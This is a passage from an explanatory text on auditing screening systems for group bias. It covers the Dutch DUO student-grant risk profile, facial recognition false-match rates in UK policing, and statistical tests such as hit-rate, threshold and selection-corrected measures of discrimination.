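A simple random sample gives an operator little information about small groups. If 9,000 of the 999,000 unflagged people belong to a minority, a sample of 2,000 will include about 18 of them. A *stratified* sample fixes the number from each group in advance. For example, investigators could check 1,000 people from the minority and 1,000 from everyone else.

| | Minority | Everyone else |
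|---|---|---|
| Unflagged people | 9,000 | 990,000 |
| People checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a check | 1 in 9 | 1 in 990 |
| Real cases found | 10 | 1 |
| Weight of each find | 9 | 990 |
| Estimated missed cases | 90 | 990 |

The weighted estimate of the total is 1,080. Applying the raw rate of 11 in 2,000 to the whole pool would instead give about 5,500. With the weights, investigators can also estimate that about 1% of unflagged people in the minority are real cases, with a range of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%.

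Oversampling the minority makes the estimate for the other group less precise. The estimate for that group's 990,000 people is based on only one find, so the number missed among them could be anything from about 25 to 5,500. Oversampling also makes an innocent member of the minority 110 times as likely to be checked as someone in the other group. A study meant to test whether a screener treats a minority unfairly can therefore subject that minority to more scrutiny. Investigators can limit this by making the checks as light as possible and stopping once they have enough data.

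### The Dutch student-grant checks

Dutch students can get a grant for living away from their parents, and some claim it while still living at home. DUO, the agency that pays the grants, used a risk profile from 2012 to 2023 to help decide whom to investigate. The profile gave higher scores to students who were younger, in vocational education or registered near their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports that it affected more than 350,000 students.

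DUO later commissioned Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that tests algorithms for bias, to examine the process. Algorithm Audit's 2024 report, *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing bias"), describes how DUO staff went through a list of students for each region, roughly from the highest score down, and chose some for a home visit. Staff could depart from the order if a student's living situation seemed unusual.

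Officials had picked the three criteria largely from experience and common sense. They set the weights using 934 students in 2010, but nobody recorded how they had selected those students. Algorithm Audit warns that if a group was over-represented among the 934, the profile could have given it too high a weight from the start.

DUO and government auditors had also drawn random samples, mainly to measure how much money the agency was losing. In 2014 they found misuse by 14 of 387 randomly chosen students (3.6%), while the regular process found it in 38.9% of the 3,179 students checked. A random sample in 2017 found 3.8%, and the regular checks in 2019 found 35.3%. The whole process, including the choices staff made, therefore found misuse about ten times as often as random selection.

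The regular checks still missed most cases. About 249,000 students received the grant in early 2014, so a rate of 3.6% implies around 9,000 cases, with a range of roughly 5,000 to 15,000. The checks found 1,238.

The random samples also show how well the profile ranked students on its own, before staff made their choices.

| Risk category | Misuse in the 2014 sample | Misuse in the 2017 sample |
|---|---|---|
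| Very high | 2 of 20 | 2 of 59 |
| High | 5 of 29 | 0 of 52 |
| Medium | 5 of 38 | 2 of 29 |
| Low | 0 of 106 | 2 of 60 |
| Very low | 1 of 125 | 2 of 49 |
| Unknown | 1 of 69 | 3 of 44 |

In 2014 the top two categories had a misuse rate of 14%, compared with 2% for everyone else. The categories therefore had predictive power, although half of the misuse was outside the top two. In 2017 the rate was 2% in the top two categories and 5% for everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance. The 2017 sample covered only vocational students, because the grant had ended for new students in higher education. DUO therefore had no good evidence that the profile could predict misuse among vocational students, yet nearly all the students it selected for visits in 2019 were in vocational education.

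DUO staff chose students for regular checks partly because they were young, in vocational education or registered near their parents. Misuse was more common among the checked students with these features, which seemed to confirm the profile. In the 2014 random sample, however, misuse was rarer among younger students, with 1 case among 139 students aged 20 or under and 13 among 248 older students. In the 2017 sample, younger students had the higher rate. Algorithm Audit concluded that the samples did not adequately support using age or type of education. There was some support for using distance from parents, mostly from the 2014 sample. Algorithm Audit recommended drawing a larger random sample before DUO used any such profile again.

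### Students with a migration background

In 2023 journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers were representing in these disputes had a migration background. DUO held no data on students' migration background, so Algorithm Audit had to wait for Statistics Netherlands to supply group totals. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) traces the share of students with a non-European background (those born outside Europe or with a parent born there) through the 2014 process.

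| Group of students | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|
| Everyone receiving the grant | 22% |
| Rated high risk by the profile | 36% |
| Selected for a check | 63% |
| Visited, no misuse found | 46% |
| Visited, misuse found | 86% |

The profile rated students with a non-European background high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. It contained no information about origin, but vocational students and those living near their parents were more likely to have a non-European background. Staff then widened the gap by selecting, among students rated high risk, those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and suggests that work instructions, such as a rule exempting student houses from visits, may have contributed.

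About 1.3% of all students with a non-European background had a home visit that found no misuse, three times the rate for students of Dutch origin. This rate is the clearest measure of the harm to innocent students, whether or not misuse was more common in one group.

Algorithm Audit says the high level of misuse found among students with a non-European background resulted "largely" from checking them too much, but the figures don't establish this. In visits with a clear outcome, inspectors found misuse by about 60% of these students and 16% of all others, a difference that more frequent checks alone would not produce. Misuse may have been more common in this group, or staff may have had stronger grounds for selecting its members. Inspectors may also have judged similar evidence more harshly, which Algorithm Audit could not investigate. Some of the misuse findings were wrong in any case,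 since Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that students won one in four court cases.

Algorithm Audit itself says nobody can tell from the available data whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often, because the random sample was too small. Only about 85 of the 387 students in the 2014 sample would have had a non-European background. If the true misuse rates were 6% in that group and 3% among other students, a stratified sample would need about 750 students from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A simple random sample would need more than 2,000 students in total.

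### The cost of random checks

Random checks mostly disturb people who have done nothing wrong. In the earlier example with one million cases, the flagged cases include 600 innocent people, and the random sample adds 1,998 more. But the selection doesn't single anyone out, since every unflagged person has the same 0.2% chance of being chosen. Investigators can reduce the burden by telling people that they were chosen by lot, relying on existing records where possible, and continuing to pay benefits during the check. Some checks, such as the American tax agency's random audits, are burdensome whatever investigators do.

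Home visits are also burdensome. In 2014 the Dutch random sample investigated 27 honest students for each one who was misusing the grant, compared with 1.3 in the regular process. To find as much misuse by random selection as the regular checks did that year, DUO would have had to investigate about 34,000 students, of whom 33,000 were honest. A small random sample alongside targeted checks requires far fewer investigations and still tests whether the targeting works.

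The Dutch government stopped using the profile in 2023 and told DUO to select students at random. In March 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination. The education ministry (Ministerie van OCW) says the government has since decided to reverse all financial measures resulting from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023, because DUO had obtained the underlying information unlawfully. Repayments began in September 2025. According to *Motie van het lid Boomsma* (Boomsma, 2026), the government also plans to pay €2,000 in compensation to students who were fined.

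A state commission set up after the childcare benefit scandal wants to go further. Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026) reports the commission's advice that public bodies stop data-driven profiling altogether, since filtering people by postcode, education or income can easily introduce forbidden distinctions. Stopping would prevent another profile like DUO's, but to find as much misuse, an agency would have to check many more honest people. The ministry is still designing a new process for the student grant. It says it must continue to check where students live, and that effective checks conflict with students' privacy.

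## Audits that separate the pool's effect from the screener's own bias

An auditor can use random samples to find what a screener misses, but not to learn why one group receives more false flags than another. With the right records, the auditor can measure how much exposure, the reference list and the software each contribute to that difference.

### Rescaling a test to a real watchlist

The National Physical Laboratory's 2025 test of the Cognitec software used only a balanced list. In its earlier study of the NEC software that police in London and South Wales use, the laboratory also estimated each group's false matches on more realistic lists (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*).

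The laboratory searched for about 400 volunteers among roughly 178,000 custody photographs, about 30,000 from each of six groups. It calculated the average number of false candidates that a search returned from each group's photographs. It then scaled each average to the number of people from that group on the realistic list and added up the results.

In a hypothetical test, a search for a man from group A returns an average of 0.006 false candidates from 30,000 photographs of group A and 0.0006 from 30,000 of group B. The list used in practice holds 3,000 people from A and 6,000 from B, a tenth and a fifth of the test numbers. The expected number of false candidates per search is 0.006 × 0.1 + 0.0006 × 0.2 = 0.00072, or one in about 1,400 searches. On a list with 30 people from A and 900 from B, the same software would return one false candidate in about 42,000 searches.

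Mansfield applied this to two hypothetical lists, one of 10,000 people for London and one of 1,000 for South Wales. Each group's share of a list matched its share of the local police force's arrests in 2020/21. The table gives the estimated false positive identification rates at two thresholds.

| Person searched for | London list, 0.60 | London list, 0.56 | South Wales list, 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
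| Asian women | under 1 in 10,000 | under 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 86,000 |
| Asian men | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 67,000 |
| Black women | 1 in 4,700 | 1 in 920 | under 1 in 100,000 |
| Black men | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 84,000 |
| White women | under 1 in 10,000 | under 1 in 10,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |
| White men | under 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,800 | 1 in 32,000 |

At a threshold of 0.60, the software's default, every group's rate on the South Wales list was below 1 in 100,000. With the same software set to 0.56, switching from the London list to the South Wales list made White men the group most at risk. The South Wales list is a tenth as long, so if it had the same mix of people, every rate would have fallen about tenfold. Instead, the rate for White men fell less than sixfold. The rate for Black men fell nearly eightyfold, because the South Wales list also has a much smaller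 share of people who resemble them.

These estimates come from 3,943 searches but far fewer people. Only four volunteers had a false match above 0.60: two Asian men, a Black man and a Black woman. The figure of 1 in 4,700 for Black women therefore depends on one woman, and the figures for White men at 0.56 depend on one man. Even if everyone had been at equal risk, there would have been about an 8% chance that none of the four was White. One of the four matched five different people, and the method counts all five.

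The long test list partly makes up for this. To be reasonably sure that a rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 searches without a false match. On a list 18 times as long, about 1,700 searches give the same assurance if false matches rise in proportion to the list's length. This isn't true of every algorithm. NIST appears to give one of NEC's as an exception, though it may not be the version the police use.

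The laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, a standard that is easy to meet in a small test. In the part of the study that used live video, seven volunteers had a false alert at 0.60, four of them Asian and three Black. White volunteers made 45% of the passes, so if the risk were equal, the chance that none of the seven would be White was about 1.5%. All seven were also aged 21 to 30, and the chance that all would fall into the same one of the study's four age groups was about 1 in 4,000. These rough calculations are hard to reconcile with Mansfield's conclusion that false alerts at 0.60 were equitable by ethnicity and age.

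In searches of stored photographs, the software ranked the correct photograph first every time, but false matches varied by demographic group, as the table above shows for the same searches. Science and Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), a police summary of the study, reports "no demographic performance variation" in these searches, which is true of finding the right person but not of false matches.

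### Splitting a gap into exposure and error rate

Rescaling isolates the effect of the list. To include exposure as well, an auditor can split the gap between two groups' error burdens. Suppose cameras scan each member of group A ten times a year with a false positive rate of 0.2%, and each member of group B once with a rate of 0.1%. Nearly everyone scanned is innocent, so the burden is 10 × 0.002 = 0.020 false flags per person in A and 0.001 in B. The gap is 0.019, and it splits like this:

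exposure part = difference in exposure × average rate = 9 × 0.0015 = 0.0135

rate part = difference in rate × average exposure = 0.001 × 5.5 = 0.0055

By this method, exposure accounts for 71% of the gap.

The method uses averages because the differences in exposure and error rate compound. If A had B's error rate, its nine extra scans would add 0.009 flags per person. If A had B's exposure, its higher error rate would add 0.001. The remaining 0.009 comes from extra errors on the extra scans, and it would be zero if the two groups had the same exposure or the same error rate. Splitting it equally between the two parts is fair but arbitrary. An auditor who assigned it all to one part would put the exposure part at either 0.009 or 0.018, so an audit should state which method it used.

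Because of the overlap, the two parts also do not predict how much a remedy would narrow the gap. Cutting A's exposure to B's level would remove 0.018 of the gap, and cutting A's error rate to B's level would remove 0.010.

Rescaling can then divide the rate part between the list and the software. Suppose that on a balanced list the rates would be 0.16% for A and 0.14% for B. A fifth of the difference in rates would remain, so the software accounts for 0.0011 of the rate part of 0.0055, and the make-up of the real list accounts for the other 0.0044. The software's own bias is then about 6% of the whole gap, and the pool accounts for the other 94%.

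The calculation behind that 94% takes the ten scans and the list as given, so the answer would be the same whether the police put cameras where robberies happen or where members of A live. It therefore doesn't prove that nothing is wrong, though an operator might present it that way. The result is a reason for the operator to check camera sites and list entries before buying new software. An auditor needs other evidence to judge whether there was a good reason for those choices.

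### Comparing hit rates

The *hit-rate test*, which economists call the outcome test, compares precision across groups, meaning how often the extra scrutiny finds something. The economist Gary Becker proposed it for lending. If Black borrowers repay more often than White borrowers, the bank has probably been demanding more of Black applicants. In police searches, bias would show up as a lower rate instead. If officers find drugs or weapons less often when they search Black drivers than when they search White drivers, they have probably been searching Black drivers on weaker suspicion.

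The test is popular because it needs no data on people whom officers did not search. But it can indicate bias where there is none and miss bias that exists. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, imagine that White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, whatever their race. They find contraband on 75% of the White drivers they search and 50% of the Black drivers, so the test wrongly indicates bias against Black drivers.

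Comparing hit rates can also miss real bias. Suppose officers search White drivers only if their chance of carrying contraband is above 10%, but search Black drivers if it is above 5%. They search 100 White drivers, each with a 30% chance, and 200 Black drivers, 100 with a 6% chance and 100 with a 54% chance. The hit rate is 30% for both races, yet officers searched 100 Black drivers whom they would not have searched had they been White.

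Both mistakes have the same cause, which researchers call *infra-marginality*. A double standard affects people near the threshold, but a hit rate is an average over everyone above it, including people any officer would have searched.

When an automated screener applies one fixed threshold to everyone, a difference in precision between groups cannot come from a double standard in the threshold. The hit-rate test is more useful for the human decisions around the screener, such as whom an officer chooses to photograph with a phone.

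### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues try to estimate the thresholds officers use when deciding whether to search a stopped driver. Their *threshold test* assumes that an officer judges the chance of finding contraband and searches if it exceeds a threshold, which may differ by race. They count a lower threshold for one race as discrimination.

A single police department's records are not enough to determine those thresholds. In one of the paper's examples, officers search 71% of red drivers and find contraband on 39% of those searched, compared with 64% and 44% for blue drivers. These rates fit thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers. They fit equally well with thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, if risk varies more among blue drivers. The rates are therefore consistent with bias against either group.

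Each race in each department has three unknowns: the threshold, the average risk among stopped drivers and the spread of that risk. The records contain only two rates for each, the search rate and the hit rate, so the researchers compare many departments. They assume that average risk and its spread each combine one effect for race and one for the department, while thresholds can vary freely. With 100 departments and four racial groups, this reduces the unknowns from 1,200 to 606, fewer than the 800 observed rates. The researchers then fit a statistical model, which moves estimates for departments with little data towards the average.

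They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments between 2009 and 2014.

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated search threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The hit rates for Black and White drivers differ by only three percentage points, but the estimated threshold for Black drivers is less than half that for White drivers. In Raleigh, the two tests contradict each other. Officers found contraband on 16% of the Black drivers they searched and 13% of the White drivers, which suggests bias against White drivers. The threshold test estimates thresholds of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for White drivers, which suggests the opposite. Simoiu and colleagues think Black drivers in Raleigh may more often have had contraband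 in plain view, and the many easy, successful searches that resulted would raise their hit rate.

The researchers also ran the test with the day of the week in place of race, and the results correctly showed little difference. But the records do not include the offence an officer suspected. If officers search on weaker suspicion when they expect cocaine rather than marijuana, and expect cocaine more often when the driver is Black, the test could wrongly indicate a racial double standard.

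One of the test's inventors has since criticised it. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, write that its results are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone do not determine them. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) says that running the test requires considerable statistical knowledge.

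Gaebler and Goel propose a simpler test that compares search rates as well as hit rates and draws a conclusion only when both point the same way. If officers search one group more often and those searches succeed less often, they are holding that group to a lower threshold. Gaebler and Goel prove this for cases where one group's share of the people at each level of risk either keeps rising or keeps falling as risk rises. The red and blue drivers don't meet this condition, because blue drivers are over-represented at both very low and very high risk. Gaebler and Goel find that the condition holds approximately in data on lending, law school admissions, bail and police stops. Across 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian agencies, their test indicates widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

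For most auditors, comparing each group's search rate and hit rate is the better place to start, since it needs only those two figures. But the comparison often gives no answer. In North Carolina, the two rates both pointed to bias against Black drivers in 57 of the 100 departments and disagreed in 42, including Raleigh.

### People missing from the records

All these tests begin with people the police have already stopped. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) argue in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that this can hide discrimination, because police keep no record of the people they see but do not stop.

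Suppose officers see 1,000 minority and 1,000 White people, and the two groups behave identically. In each group, 100 people act very suspiciously, and officers stop all of them. Officers also stop 100 slightly suspicious minority people but no slightly suspicious White people. They use force on 30% of the very suspicious minority people, 20% of the very suspicious White people and 2% of the slightly suspicious minority people.

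| | Minority | White |
|---|---|---|
| People seen | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People stopped | 200 | 100 |
| Uses of force | 32 | 20 |
| Force per stop | 16% | 20% |
| Force per person seen | 3.2% | 2.0% |

Officers stop minority people on weaker grounds and use more force against them than against other people who behave the same way. The stop records still make officers look gentler with minority people, because the needless stops mostly end peacefully and lower the average use of force per stop.

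Knox and colleagues reanalysed police stops in New York from 2003 to 2013. An analysis that assumes no bias in stopping attributes 10% of the uses of force against Black and Hispanic people to discrimination, while their corrected estimate is 39%. For handcuffing, the correction raises the number of people affected from 10,000 to about 56,000. These corrections depend on an outside estimate of what share of minority stops would not have happened if the person had been White, which they put at about a third. A later *Corrigendum* concerns the value used for one table. The analysis starts when an officer sees somebody, so it leaves out any bias in sending more officers to minority neighbourhoods.

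In *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020) accept the main argument but object to measuring the effect of race only among people who were stopped, as Knox and colleagues partly do. Even a correct estimate of that effect can suggest bias in the wrong direction. Suppose officers see 1,000 people, 100 of whom belong to a minority. Officers would stop 20% of all 1,000 only if they were minority, and another 10% only if they were White, perhaps because they seem out of place. Officers use force in 50% of their stops of minority people and 40% of their stops of White people.

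The records then contain 20 minority people and 90 White people. The 20 minority people experienced about 10 more uses of force than they would have if they were White, because officers would not have stopped them. But the 90 White people would have experienced about 36 fewer uses of force if they were minority. Across all 110 people, being minority therefore seems to protect against force, even though officers stop minority people twice as readily and use force on them more often.

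Zhao and colleagues propose a ratio that covers everyone the police see:

true risk ratio = ratio among people stopped × (odds that a stopped person is minority ÷ odds that a person seen is minority)

If minority people make up 80% of those stopped but only 25% of those seen, the correction factor is (0.8/0.2) ÷ (0.25/0.75) = 12. In New York, stopped Black people were 1.29 times as likely to experience force as stopped White people. The corrected ratio was 13.6 using a general population survey and 32.3 using a national survey of people's contacts with the police.

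That range shows how much the result depends on the outside data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that neither survey counts the people officers see. With residents as the denominator, the ratio also reflects where the police patrol, so it is closer to a comparison of burdens per person than to a measure of how officers treat the people they see.

*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) makes a different objection, that selected records are good enough for some questions. A prosecutor decides whether to charge people whom officers have already arrested, perhaps unfairly. An analyst can still measure the prosecutor's own bias by comparing similar arrest files, as long as those files include everything that influenced the prosecutor. If witness statements affect charging and are missing from the analyst's files, the estimate may be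 wrong. Gaebler and colleagues concede that the approach is hard to use when one person makes both decisions, as when an officer stops somebody and then uses force.

Flagged cases are enough to audit whether reviewers treat groups differently. If reviewers dismiss 80% of false flags for group B but only 60% for group A when the images are equally similar, the audit has found a difference in treatment. It cannot determine from flagged cases alone whether the operator had reason to scan group A more often.

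### Measuring exposure from outside

Answering that question requires a count of the people who could have been scanned or stopped. Simoiu and colleagues list several substitutes researchers have tried, including the drivers not at fault in two-car crashes, who should roughly resemble the drivers on the road. Other researchers compare stops in daylight with stops after dark, when it is harder for officers to see a driver's race. Zhao and colleagues point out that this works only if the same mix of people drives at both times.

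Location data from phones are much better. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) matched Florida's records of speeding violations with data from 222,838 drivers in the state for the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose app transmits location and speed every ten seconds. At the same speed, minority drivers were 24% to 33% more likely than White drivers to receive a speeding ticket.

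The location data show how long each group spent speeding, so an audit can compare tickets per hour of speeding. Suppose police ticket 300 drivers from each of two groups of equal size, but one group spent 10,000 hours speeding and the other 12,500. The first group received 30 tickets per 1,000 hours of speeding and the second received 24, so the first group's rate was 25% higher even though the ticket counts were equal.

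*New data fill long-standing gaps in the study of policing* (2025), a commentary published alongside the Lyft study, describes such data as a way forward for the field. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, cautions that the findings may not apply to other drivers or other states, and suggests that speed cameras could reduce selective enforcement. A camera would ticket everyone who speeds past it, but the choice of roads would still determine who passes it.

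### What an operator should log

An operator can make most of these audits possible by keeping a few extra records.

| What the auditor wants to measure | What the operator should record |
|---|---|
| Effect of the list | The size and make-up of each list, and the score and group of each false candidate in tests |
| Exposure | Scans by place and hour, estimates of who was scanned, and the reason for choosing each site |
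| The software's error rates | The software version, threshold and image quality, and results from known volunteers |
| Treatment of flags | What the reviewer saw, what the reviewer decided and whether the flag was right |
| Repeated errors | Which list entry caused each false flag |

The exposure records matter most, because nobody can reconstruct them later. London's ten false alerts are hard to interpret mainly because nobody knows who made up the crowd. Operators can count people without keeping their faces. For the NEC study, staff watched one minute of every half-hour of video, counted the people walking towards the camera, and estimated that 7,000 to 38,000 people passed per deployment. An operator could do the same, and ask a sample of passers-by for their ethnicity and how often they come that way. For a benefits model or an agent monitor, the equivalent is a log of every case or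 action scored, including those that raised no flag.

### The international standard

The main standard for this kind of testing is ISO/IEC 19795-10, *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024). It covers systems that recognise people from faces, fingerprints and similar traits. Before testing, the tester must write a plan that specifies the groups, the error measures, the size of difference that matters and the number of people needed to detect it. The tester must also report how the test conditions differ from real use.

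The standard advises testers to record people's demographic groups when they collect the images, rather than guess them from the images. A distorting lens, for example, could change both the group a tester assigns to a face and the score the software gives it, which would create a false link between the two. This is also a reason to ask passers-by their ethnicity instead of judging it from video.

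For tests with more than two groups, one of the standard's measures divides the highest error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. For the NEC estimates at a threshold of 0.56, this ratio is about 3.8 on the London list, where Black women have the highest rate, and 2.5 on the South Wales list, where White men do. A buyer who saw only one of these figures would learn little about how the software would perform on another list. At 0.60 the London ratio cannot be calculated, because some groups had no false matches, which makes the geometric mean zero.

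ISO/IEC leaves regulators and buyers to decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable, and gives no guidance on finding what causes the difference. Like the fairness measures that Hedden tested, its measures leave out how often an operator scans each group. ISO/IEC lists the 2024 edition as due for revision, which would be a good opportunity to require testers to report expected exposure as well.
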